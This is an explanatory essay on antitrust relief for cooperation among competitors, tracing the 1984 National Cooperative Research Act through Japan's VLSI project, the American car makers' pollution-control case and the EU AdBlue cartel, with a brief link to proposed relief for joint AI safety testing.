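# Antitrust relief justified by foreign competition: the National Cooperative Research Act, SEMATECH and joint AI safety testing

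## Antitrust law and the fear of Japan before 1984

Antitrust relief is any legal change or official assurance that lowers the antitrust risk of cooperation between competitors. Congress granted such relief to joint research through the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, when American electronics companies were losing markets to Japanese ones. From 1987 the federal government paid for half of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, and in 1993 Congress extended the 1984 act to joint production. In 2026, advocates requested similar relief for artificial intelligence developers so that they could test each other's models for dangerous failures or agree on a slower pace. These advocates often cite competition with China, as earlier advocates cited competition with Japan.

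Whether companies needed the relief of 1984 depends on what the law already allowed them.

### What competitors may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination and conspiracy in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would outlaw most business, because nearly every contract restrains somebody. A mill that promises its whole output to one buyer, for example, cannot sell to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court settled on a narrower reading that forbids only unreasonable restraints. Judges have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable. Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, describes how the law stood when Congress took up joint research.

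Under the per se rule, competitors who fix prices or divide up territories break the law by agreeing to do so, even if they can show that the price was fair or that the arrangement saved money. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. In 1918 Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic list of things to consider: the facts peculiar to the business, its condition before and after the restraint, the restraint's history, and the purpose behind it. The choice of rule matters a great deal to a defendant, because a plaintiff in a per se case has to prove little more than the agreement itself. In a rule of reason case, the two sides argue about the market, the firms' power in it and the likely effects, so a company can argue that its project is harmless.

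Joint ventures complicate antitrust analysis because they nearly always come with side conditions. Two firms that develop a material together may promise to keep the results secret, or not to run a rival project. Lawyers call such promises ancillary restraints, and courts ask whether the venture reasonably needs them. Courts would normally let the firms keep a shared laboratory's results secret, but would not let them agree to charge the same price for products that each designed alone, since no research depends on that agreement. Calling the whole arrangement a joint venture would not make the price agreement legal. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1951 in a case against the bearing maker Timken.

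The government can enforce these rules through criminal prosecution. In the mid-1980s an individual risked three years in prison, and a company risked a $1 million fine. Private suits worried companies more. Under the Clayton Act, a second antitrust statute, anyone injured by a violation can sue for treble damages (three times the actual loss) plus attorney's fees. An outsider who lost $10 million can collect $30 million. If a company's lawyers see a 5 percent chance that a court will wrongly condemn a project, trebling raises the expected damages from $500,000 to $1.5 million, not counting trial costs. A prosecutor's decision to leave the project alone does not stop a rival from suing.

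That is why the form of relief matters. An exemption is a statute that removes defined conduct from the antitrust laws, so neither the government nor a private plaintiff has an antitrust case. A safe harbor protects conduct from some or all liability if it meets defined conditions. The European Economic Community's rule on joint research, in force from March 1985, was officially called a "block exemption" but worked like a safe harbor. Competing manufacturers lost its protection if together they made more than 20 percent of the products that the research might improve or replace.

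Guidance is weaker than either because it only states how an enforcement agency intends to apply the law, and it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission warned in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) that guidelines cannot remove judgment and discretion from enforcement. Agencies can also withdraw guidance. According to the legal survey *Joint Ventures*, the two agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024, on the ground that they were no longer reliable.

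### Joint research in court, and mostly out of it

In 1976 the law professor Joseph Brodley called the law of joint ventures "one of the darkest corners of antitrust", partly because it lacked recent precedents, as he recalled in *Joint Ventures and the Justice Department's Antitrust Guide for International Operations* (1979). The law on joint research was unclear mainly because there had been so few cases. Wright found no case in which a court had held joint research and development as such to violate the antitrust laws. The Justice Department had never challenged a pure research venture free of ancillary restraints, and it had never brought criminal charges over joint research. It had challenged one research program, the car makers' joint work on pollution control, and that case ended in a consent decree in 1969.

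The uncertainty came from Supreme Court decisions condemning several joint ventures outside research. The Court had never overruled these decisions, and their language was broad enough to frighten a cautious lawyer, but all of them involved competitors who had used the venture to fix prices, allocate markets or pool products. Merger law added to the uncertainty when the partners set up a separate company, since a venture can also be illegal if it removes a firm that might otherwise have entered the market alone. The government had never won a case against a research venture on that ground either.

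Joint research can still harm competition. Managers who meet to plan a laboratory can also discuss prices. Companies that would have raced each other to an invention may slow down, with or without an agreement to do so. And if the venture's results become essential to the trade, firms outside it may be shut out. The economists Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig, whom Wright quotes, gave a useful test for whether a venture will slow innovation. A research venture speeds innovation when the partners' main research rivals are outsiders, but may slow it when the partners have more to lose from each other's advances than from falling behind together. Foreign competition is therefore relevant to ordinary antitrust analysis. If American chip makers feared Hitachi more than they feared one another, a joint laboratory was less likely to slow their research.

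The case that came closest to condemning joint research concerned camera flashes. In 1967 Sylvania brought Kodak the magicube, a new flash that needed no battery. Kodak agreed to develop it jointly on condition that Sylvania tell no other camera maker about it, and later obtained the same promise from General Electric for another flash. Berkey Photo, a Kodak competitor, sued, and a jury found the secrecy agreements an unreasonable restraint of trade. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that the jury had enough evidence for that finding, because General Electric had kept a desirable product off the market for two years for Kodak's convenience, with no technical reason.

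The same court declined to treat joint development as illegal per se, writing that such programs can benefit competition. It listed the factors to weigh: the partners' size and market shares, what each contributed and received, whether either would have done the work alone or with a smaller partner, and whether the side conditions fitted the venture's purpose. Kodak's legal trouble came from its dominance and the secrecy clause. But a consortium of an industry's leading firms still faced some legal risk after *Berkey*, because the court also suggested that a powerful venture may have to share results that outsiders cannot do without.

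In 1980 the Justice Department tried to ease fears about joint research with its *Antitrust Guide Concerning Research Joint Ventures*. The Department said the rule of reason applies whenever firms have a legitimate business purpose for doing research jointly. It would consider the nature of the research, the identity of the partners, the industry, and the accompanying restraints. Basic research in an industry of many firms, with limited restraints, would not violate the law. Joint research would seldom raise concern if the firms did not compete, or if they were competitors with small market shares and the restraints were reasonable.

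The guide was favorable to joint research, but it did not bind the courts or even the Department. It was also least reassuring about the kind of venture that people had begun to want by then, a national consortium of the large firms in a concentrated industry.

### Losing the memory chip

American companies invented the semiconductor chip and long dominated its manufacture. AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the transistor after the Second World War, and AT&T licensed it widely. According to *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999), AT&T expected to gain more from other firms' improvements than it lost in royalties. The licensing drew many new firms into the industry, and they competed intensely.

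*The Chrysanthemum Meets the Eagle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the first public campaign against Japanese high-technology imports to transistors, most of which arrived inside cheap consumer electronics. Televisions, calculators and digital watches then went through the same cycle, in which American firms introduced a product and Japanese firms imitated and improved it. The more advanced American producers could tolerate this because they expected to be making newer products by the time Japanese firms caught up.

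Japanese firms gained market share faster in memory chips than in semiconductors as a whole. Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the standard chip in which a computer holds the data it is working on, and in the 1980s it drove the whole semiconductor business. The Los Angeles Times (1986) published estimates by Dataquest, a market research firm, for random-access memory of all types. Japanese makers' share of sales, measured in dollars, rose from 27 percent in 1980 to 60 percent in 1985, by which time American makers had fallen to 39 percent. (The article leaves unclear whether these are shares of the world market, then worth about $1.65 billion, or of the American part of it.) For chips of all kinds, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that North American firms still held 57.7 percent of the world market in 1980 and that Japanese firms held 52.1 percent by 1989.

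The worst news came too late to influence the 1984 act. In June 1985 the American chip makers' trade association filed a complaint with the US Trade Representative. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Micron and Intel then filed complaints that Japanese firms were dumping memory chips (selling them abroad at unfairly low prices). The dispute led to the US–Japan chip agreement of 1986.

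Congress faced a broader decline in 1984. The United States had lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980, according to figures Wright cites, and the 1984 current account deficit exceeded $100 billion. *The Administration's Legislation* (Morron 1985) lists several of the many explanations people offered, including inflation and taxes that reduced the savings available for risky investment, erratic government policy, and the belief that antitrust law handicapped American firms. The evidence that firms were underinvesting in research was mixed. National research spending had fallen from 2.9 percent of output in the mid-1960s but had recovered to 2.6 percent in 1982–84, and companies' own spending had grown by 6.6 percent a year since 1976.

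### The VLSI project

The antitrust explanation had the best story behind it, which was about a Japanese laboratory. From 1976 to 1980, five Japanese companies worked together, with government money, on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the packing of far more circuits onto a chip than the technology of the 1970s allowed. In *From Imitation to Innovation*, Sakakibara (1983) reconstructed the project from its internal records and interviews with participants.

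The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, all of which made both chips and computers. The budget was about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years. The government lent about 30 billion yen of this interest-free, though the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* gives 29 billion and calls it a subsidy. The target was IBM, which was rumored to be planning a new generation of computers built on such chips for 1978 or 1980.

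Sakakibara found that the Japanese companies cooperated reluctantly and under government pressure, though Americans tended to picture a harmonious national plan. Politicians of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party came up with the idea of a common laboratory in 1975. The companies opposed it, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which would have to run the program, doubted that it could work. Its doubts were reasonable, since in 1971 it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs, and even the partners within a pair had barely cooperated. This time the companies went along because the subsidies depended on it, and then spent about half a year arguing over where to put the laboratory.

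The five companies did only part of the work jointly. About 100 researchers, most on loan from the companies, worked together in a wing of NEC's research center in Kawasaki on what the project called common and basic technology, including drawing circuits with electron beams and growing purer silicon crystals. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi formed one group for applied work, which was closer to actual products, and NEC and Toshiba formed another. The groups' laboratories were spread among the member companies, and the two groups shared little information with each other. All five firms kept competing in the chip market during the project.

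Patent applications give a rough measure of how much the five companies invented together. The project produced more than 1,000 applications, about half of them from the common laboratory. In 16 percent of the applications the inventors came from different companies, while 58 percent named a single applicant. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the common laboratory, thought 16 percent respectable for people on loan from competitors. He may be right, but by this measure the companies still did most of their inventing separately.

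The common laboratory was also unusual in Japan. MITI was subsidizing around forty research associations at the time, and none of the others had one.

### Did American law forbid what Japan encouraged?

Supporters of antitrust relief contrasted Japanese law with American law. Senator Dennis DeConcini complained during the 1984 debates that Japanese antitrust law did not prohibit companies from doing joint research in computers, microelectronics, lasers and robots. He was right about Japanese law, but American law did not prohibit such research either, and the Justice Department had said so in writing in 1980.

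Japanese companies could get more legal certainty than American companies before starting a joint research venture. A Japanese law of 1961 let companies pool staff and capital for long-term research, and MITI could approve a research venture and exempt its members from the antimonopoly law, as Wright explains. An American venture had a good legal position and a favorable but nonbinding guide, but there were very few precedents, and a private plaintiff could sue for treble damages. The text of the two countries' laws cannot show how many useful projects this uncertainty stopped. The contrast supports modest relief that settles the legal standard and limits damages, but it gives much less support to an exemption.

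### How much the project contributed

The American argument also assumed that the VLSI project had worked, and Sakakibara had no doubt that it had. Tarui told him that Japanese chip technology had caught up with IBM's and had probably passed it in electron-beam work. Foreign suppliers, mostly American, provided some 70 to 80 percent of Japan's chip-making equipment in the project's first years, but about half in 1980. The project may well have contributed to that decline, since around fifty other companies, including Canon, had helped build experimental machines for its laboratory.

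This is decent evidence that the laboratory did good work, but weak evidence about market share. The praise comes largely from the man in charge, and Sakakibara had no way to compare the outcome with what five strong companies would have done on their own. Sakakibara's estimate of the project's relative size also looks doubtful. He puts its annual budget at two or three times what the five companies could have spent on semiconductor research in a year, which implies that they could have spent 6 to 9 billion yen. Yet they paid about 10 billion a year into the project. Either the project drew a great deal of new private money or the estimate of the companies' ordinary spending is too low. Mark Shepherd, the chairman of Texas Instruments, was unimpressed by the project's budget and said his company alone spent as much on research.

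Later scholarship has been more skeptical of the Japanese model. As late as 1989, a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the American chip industry "too fragmented" to meet better-organized competition. Langlois and Steinmueller, writing after American firms had recovered, reject the idea that Japan had found a superior industrial structure or policy. They attribute Japan's success in the 1980s to a match between its firms' existing abilities and the circumstances of the time, especially the kind of customers they had. They add that government policies often had effects very different from those intended. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also links part of Japan's gain in memory chips to demand from the boom in 16-bit personal computers.

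*Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura 2009) recounts that Japanese officials were so pleased with the VLSI project that they launched a series of similar consortia when the industry slumped in the 1990s. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, however, the country ran no comparable joint chip project of government and industry between 1980 and 1995, and its firms took more than half of the world market in those years. Delayed benefits from the VLSI project's Kawasaki laboratory would explain that timing, but it would also make sense if the project had little effect.

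## Joint research by car makers on pollution control

In the 1950s American car makers began joint research on equipment to clean car exhaust. Unlike the five companies in Japan's VLSI project, which expected to make money from better chips, the car makers had little wish to sell the equipment they were researching. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the program to delay the equipment, but no court ever decided whether this was true.

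### Why the companies worked together

California began its air pollution program in 1947. In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, put gasoline vapor, ozone and nitrogen oxides into a plexiglass chamber, exposed them to ultraviolet light and produced an irritating haze with the properties of smog. Until then the car makers had denied that cars contributed to air pollution. When Haagen-Smit's theory won general acceptance, they admitted that they did and gave the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built about 99 percent of American cars, trucks and buses.

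This history comes from a memorandum that Representative Phillip Burton of California published in the Congressional Record (1971). His sources had told him it was a confidential Justice Department document recommending criminal charges. The memorandum was written to argue for a prosecution, so its evidence is selective, but it quotes company letters, committee minutes and grand jury testimony at length.

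The companies had little commercial reason to clean up exhaust, because buyers would not pay for it. The head of General Motors' fuels and lubricants department wrote to a colleague that the company could not justify developing exhaust devices "on a business basis". He thought the only hope of a return was a law requiring them.

In public, executives presented the joint program as a civic duty. James Zeder, a vice president of Chrysler, said in April 1955 that competition was ordinarily the best way to get results from research. But he said companies could sometimes solve a problem faster by sharing knowledge and dividing the work when the public interest was at stake. But according to the minutes of the association's patent committee, which had met two weeks earlier, the engineers' committee had repeatedly said that no company should be able to "capitalize upon or obtain competitive advantage"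 by solving the smog problem.

On July 1, 1955, the companies signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal judge's opinion in a later suit, each company also had to give the others all its technical data on the licensed devices, and the companies agreed through the association's engineering committee not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others concurred. Real considered the cross-license lawful in itself. The promises about publication and release are harder to defend, because they let a company that was behind in development hold back one that was ahead.

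### What the government alleged

The government charged General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association with conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying outsiders' patents, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the complaint also listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators, and that the alleged delay went back to 1953.

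The published evidence is better on installation than on research. A former head of emissions work at American Motors testified that the "non-competitive" approach covered installing and marketing devices as well as developing them. A Du Pont employee who visited Detroit in January 1960 reported that the manufacturers would fit a device only to cars for California, and only after the state had approved and requested it. The manufacturers had told California to expect a year between its choice of a device and the first cars fitted with it. An association memorandum of January 1965 described the industry as not "prepared or desirous" to start any voluntary national program.

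These documents show that the companies took a common position on when to install devices, but they don't prove that the agreement caused it. A car maker deciding alone might also have waited until the law required a device, since it would have had to pay for something its customers did not want.

The most specific claims about dates came from states and cities that sued after the government did. Real summarizes two of them. The first concerned positive crankcase ventilation, which captures fumes that leak past the pistons and feeds them back into the engine. The plaintiffs said the companies could have installed it from the 1960 model year but waited until the 1961 models in California and the 1963 models elsewhere. The second claim was that a more complete version, the closed crankcase system, was ready for the 1961 models. The companies fitted it in California from January 1964 and nationwide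 from the 1968 models, seven model years after the plaintiffs said it was ready.

### A settlement without a trial

After an eighteen-month investigation, the government dismissed the grand jury without an indictment. The Justice Department then brought a civil case, which the two sides took eight months to settle with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept without a trial.

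Several states, cities and counties tried to stop the consent decree because it would not count as evidence of a violation in their own suits for treble damages. They wanted either a trial or an admission of liability that they could use in those suits. The companies refused to admit liability, and the court approved the decree in October 1969. But it arranged for the Justice Department to keep the grand jury evidence so that private plaintiffs could obtain it if they showed good cause. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the judgment the following March.

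The decree ended the joint program. It also prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the summary published with Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*. The ban on a united front mattered because regulators depended on the companies to learn what was technically possible. If all four companies gave the same answer, regulators could not use the most optimistic estimate to question the others.

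Twenty-two states and some counties, cities and individuals went ahead with their own suits. An appeals court rejected the states' damage claims in 1973. The plaintiffs then asked for an order making the companies install pollution controls, free or at a reduced price, on cars already sold without them. Judge Real dismissed the suits. He thought the plaintiffs were really complaining of a public nuisance, and that the smog came from lawful competition to sell cars. Duniway (1976), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, upheld the dismissal for the appeals court because an antitrust injunction must serve an antitrust purpose, such as ending a violation or restoring competition. Cleaning the air was not such a purpose, and the alleged conspiracy had already stopped. Real had assumed for his ruling that there was some agreement to delay installation, but neither judge decided whether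 there had been one.

The government relaxed the decree two years before Congress passed the 1984 act. The Justice Department and the companies first agreed to relax it in August 1981. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that they had skipped a legally required procedure in which the Department explains the change and invites public comment. Judge Jesse Curtis agreed and set the deal aside that November.

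A year later, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved new terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The companies could do joint research and submit joint statements to regulators, but they still could not agree to delay installing pollution controls, restrain one another's decisions about installation dates, or promise not to file individual statements. They also had to license the patents from the old program without royalties to anyone who asked. The judgment was to expire after five years, in November 1987.

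### The car makers' defense

Controlling car pollution was technically difficult, and the chemistry was new. The companies argued that they would have made less progress separately, and Time reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together.

The surviving list of their technical reports suggests that much of the joint work was real. In the two years before the settlement, the association's panels compared measurements between laboratories, studied how humidity affects readings of nitrogen oxides, and reviewed charcoal canisters for trapping fuel vapor. Foreign rivals Toyota, Nissan, Renault and Mercedes-Benz also contributed papers to the panels, though nothing in the list shows that they joined any agreement to delay.

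The companies also showed signs of continuing to compete. Each claimed major contributions of its own to the devices in use by 1973. Chrysler had insisted on modifying the engine while others favored add-on devices, and Real thought calling the program "cooperative" was therefore a euphemism. The plaintiffs chose not to prove any specific delay in development, or any conspiracy to keep independent device makers out of the business.

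Real nonetheless called the program's results "less than spectacular" and wrote that individual companies had often used the agreement for selfish ends. By 1973 the plaintiffs themselves said that the manufacturers were "competing like crazy" on pollution control. Some of this new effort was surely due to the Clean Air Act of 1970, which demanded large cuts in car emissions, so it is weaker evidence against the old agreement than it would otherwise be.

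On this evidence, the agreement probably reduced the pressure on each company to introduce pollution controls first. The length of the delay is unknown, and the plaintiffs' dates are claims that were never tested at trial.

### The diesel agreement in Europe

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided a similar case in July 2021. It found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded over diesel exhaust cleaning between 2009 and 2014.

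Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which a car can remove by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Up to a point, a larger dose removes more of the gas, but it also uses up the solution faster, so cleaner exhaust requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also shared estimates of average AdBlue consumption. These numbers limit how thoroughly a car can clean its exhaust. For example, a car with a 16-liter tank and a promised range of 16,000 kilometers can use only one liter per 1,000 kilometers on average, even if its engineers know that two liters would clean better.

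All three companies had the technology to clean exhaust more thoroughly than European law required. The Commission objected that they had assured one another that none of them would do so. Each company then knew that it did not have to compete by advertising a cleaner diesel, or worry that a rival would.

The Commission accepted other parts of the cooperation. The companies could standardize the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. A common filler neck lets drivers use the same pumps for every make of car, and each company can still choose its own tank size.

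The fines came to about €875 million, of which Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies admitted their part and settled, whereas the American companies had made no admission in 1969.

European law has covered limits on innovation since the 1957 treaty, which Wright quotes as banning agreements involving "limitations or control of production, markets, technical development or investment". But this was the first time the Commission had condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing, and it lowered the fines for that reason. Volkswagen objected that the companies had never put what was discussed into practice and that no customer had suffered. The Commission did not have to prove otherwise, because it treated the agreement as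 anticompetitive by its nature. The decision therefore doesn't establish how much dirtier the agreement made the cars.

### How shared research can limit effort

Companies can share research and still compete. Agreements endanger that competition when they make each company consider how much improving its own product would hurt its rivals.

Suppose one of four car makers can develop a cleaner exhaust system for $20 million. Being first would bring it $40 million in profit before development costs, $30 million of which would come from its three rivals' lost sales. Acting alone, the company develops the system and gains $20 million. If the four decide together, they also count the rivals' losses. As a group they would spend $20 million to earn only $10 million more, so they don't develop the system, even though it would have given the public cleaner air.

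The first company to develop a working pollution control device could also gain an advantage through regulation. Announcing the device would show regulators that they could require one. Rivals would then have to develop their own, license the first company's or buy one from an outside supplier. In the 1950s, this gave the other companies a reason to want the announcement delayed.

Several kinds of contract term can turn four separate decisions into a joint one:

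- A license that covers future patents gives rivals each new invention as soon as it exists, so the inventor loses most of the reward for being first.
- A ban on publishing or releasing results without everyone's consent allows any company to hold back the others. It also keeps regulators and customers from learning what is possible.
- An agreed installation date, tank size or refill range sets the limit directly.
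- Joint valuation of outsiders' patents leaves an independent inventor facing one buyer instead of several. A promise to buy a patent only if everyone else can have it on equally good terms removes the advantage of buying first.
- An agreement to speak to regulators only jointly hides any disagreement about what is feasible.

The 1982 judgment addressed every item on this list except the European tank sizes and refill ranges. It prohibited agreements on installation dates and on withholding individual statements from regulators. The companies had to send the Justice Department copies of most new agreements that cross-licensed future patents, restricted publicity about research, valued outsiders' patents jointly or set such conditions on buying them. None of those terms is always harmful. Partners may need to keep research secret for a time in order to file a patent, and a cross-license can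 prevent lawsuits that would stop everyone's work. The filing requirement let the government judge such terms case by case, much as a court does under the rule of reason. Congress later put some restrictive terms outside the protection of the 1984 act.

Companies can also limit their efforts without promising anything, if they tell each other enough about their plans. On December 17, 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each presented their emission controls for 1970 to an association panel. If no rival planned to do more than the law required, each company could see that it was safe to do only what the law required. The exchange of AdBlue consumption estimates could have had the same effect in Europe.

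A strict legal standard reduces this danger but does not remove it. Once the law requires a device, every company needs one, and sharing research helps them meet the standard sooner and more cheaply. They still have no shared interest in exceeding it, and the German companies' limit was about what the law required. When no standard exists yet, as in the 1950s or with a pacing agreement between AI developers today, the companies' own agreement determines how much effort they make.

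Work on common measurements carries less risk. The American panels that checked laboratories' readings against each other made it easier to compare cars, without needing to know how clean any company planned to make its next model.

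## The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984

American electronics companies began large-scale joint research before Congress changed the law. In 1982 they set up two organizations under the ordinary antitrust rules. The Semiconductor Research Corporation used money from chip makers to fund university research. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC, hired its own scientists, and its leaders became among the most persistent advocates of the 1984 act.

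### MCC and the Justice Department

MCC was a separate company in Austin, Texas, owned by the firms that wanted its research. By 1986 it had more than twenty shareholders, including Control Data, Kodak, Boeing and National Semiconductor. Wright points out that these were mostly very large companies, unlike the small firms that pool money because none can afford a laboratory. MCC's shareholders invested $600 million in work on computer architecture, chip packaging, software and computer-aided chip design. Control Data expected its $14 million to give it access, within three years, to research that had cost about $119 million.

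In December 1982 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division told MCC that it would not challenge the company's formation. The Division did not clear the research itself, because it thought a venture of this kind could reduce competition in research. It planned to review each program once MCC had chosen it. It finished that review in March 1985 and announced that it would not challenge the programs.

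The Division's first answer did not prevent private plaintiffs from suing. In January 1983, a month after MCC received it, the plaintiffs' lawyer Joseph Alioto wrote to the chairmen of the shareholder companies, threatening an antitrust suit. MCC's founders later told Congress that many companies had hesitated to join because they feared liability.

MCC is therefore decent evidence that the fear of antitrust liability was real and made it harder to recruit for a consortium. But the companies went ahead without any relief, so the case does little to show that antitrust law prevented joint research.

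### Ten bills

Federal officials had considered exempting research ventures from antitrust law as early as 1979. IPMall's *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, a guide to the act's legislative history, lists two bills from the Congress of 1981–82. Serious work started in January 1983, and over the next eighteen months the House and Senate judiciary committees considered ten bills.

Congress could have exempted joint research altogether or written a safe harbor for ventures below a certain size. It never seriously considered a safe harbor, and Wright suggests this may be because it was hard to write a formula for deciding which ventures deserved one. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division until late 1983, did offer a possible threshold when he testified that a venture with 15 to 20 percent of the research in its market was unlikely to harm competition. That is close to the limit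 the European rule used from 1985.

The milder option was to guarantee that courts would judge joint research under the rule of reason and to limit the damages private plaintiffs could collect. The American Bar Association supported this and wanted companies to get the limit on damages without having to report their ventures to the government, but Congress made reporting a condition of the limit.

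President Reagan's bill, the National Productivity and Innovation Act of September 1983, covered much more than joint research. Morron describes its separate titles on intellectual property licensing, patent and copyright misuse, and process patents. The Justice Department withdrew the proposals on arrangements such as patent pools to study them further. The final act kept the bill's Senate number, S. 1841, but dealt only with joint research.

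The House passed its version of the bill by 417 votes to 0 on May 1, 1984, and the Senate passed its own by 97 to 0 on July 31. A conference committee then had to settle the definition of a research venture, the scope of the notification, and whether a plaintiff who lost should pay the defendants' lawyers. Reagan signed the final bill on October 11.

Although the votes were unanimous, members of Congress disagreed about how much to protect joint research ventures from antitrust suits. Senator Robert Dole, a Republican, argued that such ventures posed little risk to competition by definition. Democrats such as Howard Metzenbaum worried that reducing damages and making losing plaintiffs pay defendants' legal fees would remove the reason to bring private suits. The conference compromise reduced the damages companies faced if they disclosed their venture, and made plaintiffs pay those fees only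 for suits they should never have brought.

Members of both parties defended the bill as a way to help American companies compete abroad, and Representative Carlos Moorhead of California wanted every provision interpreted with that purpose in mind. But Congress did not require a venture to face foreign competition to qualify for protection. Cement makers with no foreign rival could get the same protection as chip makers losing sales to Hitachi, and a majority of the ventures that registered in the first fifteen months worked in older fields such as concrete, steel fabrication and truck transmissions. The 1984 text also did not bar foreign companies from joining ventures.

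### Whether antitrust law had stopped any research

Bruce Merrifield, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the Senate that no major company's lawyer would let its chief executive risk treble damages and criminal penalties for a joint research program. He was exaggerating, since MCC's shareholders had already taken that risk. Baxter disagreed about the criminal penalties. He did not think any lawyer would seriously suggest that fear of prosecution had deterred a genuine research project.

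Baxter himself argued more carefully that the risk of paying treble damages after a mistaken judgment would lead companies to give up some legal projects. This reasoning is sound, but we can't tell from it how many projects companies gave up.

Justice Department officials testified that legal uncertainty was holding back joint research, but they could not name any venture that companies had abandoned because of it. The general counsel of the National Science Foundation could identify only twenty-one joint ventures formed from 1977 to 1979 that did research without also producing or selling anything. Seven a year is very few for an economy of that size. Fear of antitrust suits might explain the low number, but the available figures did not settle the matter.

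The difficulty of running a joint venture may also have discouraged companies from doing research together. Joseph Brodley, the law professor who had complained about the obscurity of joint venture law, testified that this difficulty was what put businesses off. Partners with equal shares can deadlock, and they may disagree about what to study or where to put the laboratory. The Japanese companies in the VLSI project quarreled over a site for half a year, even though antitrust law was not their problem. Some companies also refuse to share what they know, which is why Monsanto would not do joint biotechnology research with DuPont or Dow Chemical.

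Another law professor, Lawrence Sullivan, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that he saw no evidence that antitrust fears deterred any useful venture limited to research. Wright reports that Congress essentially ignored the academic critics.

Antitrust law had probably stopped few large projects. The hearings went on for months, industry wanted the bill, and any company that had dropped a good project on legal advice had a strong reason to come forward. Representative Ed Zschau testified that no Silicon Valley firm had expressed disagreement with the bill. Still, the lack of examples does not prove that the critics were right, because a company lawyer can talk an executive out of a project in the first meeting and leave no public record. When the U.S. Congress amended the act in 1993, it found that businesses "may have been mistakenly" treating antitrust law as an obstacle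 to useful cooperation, which is a much weaker claim than Merrifield's.

### What counts as joint research

U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984) takes up only five pages. It defines a joint research and development venture as any group of activities by two or more persons, including attempts to make a contract, for one or more of four purposes:

- "theoretical analysis, experimentation, or systematic study of phenomena or observable facts";
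- "the development or testing of basic engineering techniques";
- turning scientific or technical findings into practical applications for experiment and demonstration, including "experimental production and testing of models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes";
- "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research information".

Testing appears twice in this list. The last item is broad enough to cover companies that only pool results from their own laboratories. The partners may build shared facilities, keep their work secret, apply for patents and license what they invent. They do not have to form a separate company as MCC's shareholders did.

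The act's text plainly includes prototypes and practical applications. Wright reads it more narrowly, concluding that a venture must limit itself to basic research to keep the act's benefits. According to the conference committee's report, the act does not protect companies whose sole purpose is to prepare a product for the market. Two truck makers could therefore build an experimental transmission together and test whether the design works, but they would fall outside the act if they only ran the final checks on next year's model.

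### Conduct left out of the definition

Congress removed three kinds of conduct from the definition, even where companies carry it out alongside genuine research.

The first is the exchange of information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the research reasonably requires it. Partners choosing a furnace for a shared laboratory have to discuss what furnaces cost, but the research doesn't require them to tell each other what they will charge for steel.

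Congress also excluded agreements that restrict, require or otherwise involve a member's production or marketing of any product, even if the research reasonably requires them. The only exception is for proprietary information that the venture developed, such as patents and trade secrets. If two chip makers invent a manufacturing process together, the act covers their agreement on how to license the process but not an agreement on how many chips each will make with it.

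The last exclusion covers agreements that restrict or require a member's participation in other research, or the sale, licensing or sharing of inventions made outside the venture. The act does not protect these agreements unless they are reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or of secrets that a member contributed. A company might, for example, promise that engineers who have seen a partner's designs will not work on a competing project for a year. A promise by the whole company to stop its own research in the field would be much harder to justify as protecting secrets.

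These exclusions would have covered most of what the Justice Department disliked about the car makers' pollution program. The agreement on when to install devices concerned production, and the duty to license each company's own later inventions to the others concerned work done outside the venture. But the panels that compared laboratory measurements would have fitted the definition easily. Kodak's secrecy agreement with Sylvania would probably have fallen outside it, because Sylvania had invented the magicube before the two companies began working together.

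Companies must defend excluded conduct under ordinary antitrust law, but it is not automatically illegal, and a court may still apply the rule of reason.

### The rule of reason for research

Courts must judge joint research that fits the definition by its reasonableness, considering all relevant factors affecting competition, rather than treat it as illegal per se. The same standard applies in suits under state antitrust laws. This protection applies whether or not the companies notify anyone.

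Courts were already leaning this way, so Wright regards much of the act as restating existing law. The instruction to consider effects on competition in "relevant research and development markets" is newer.

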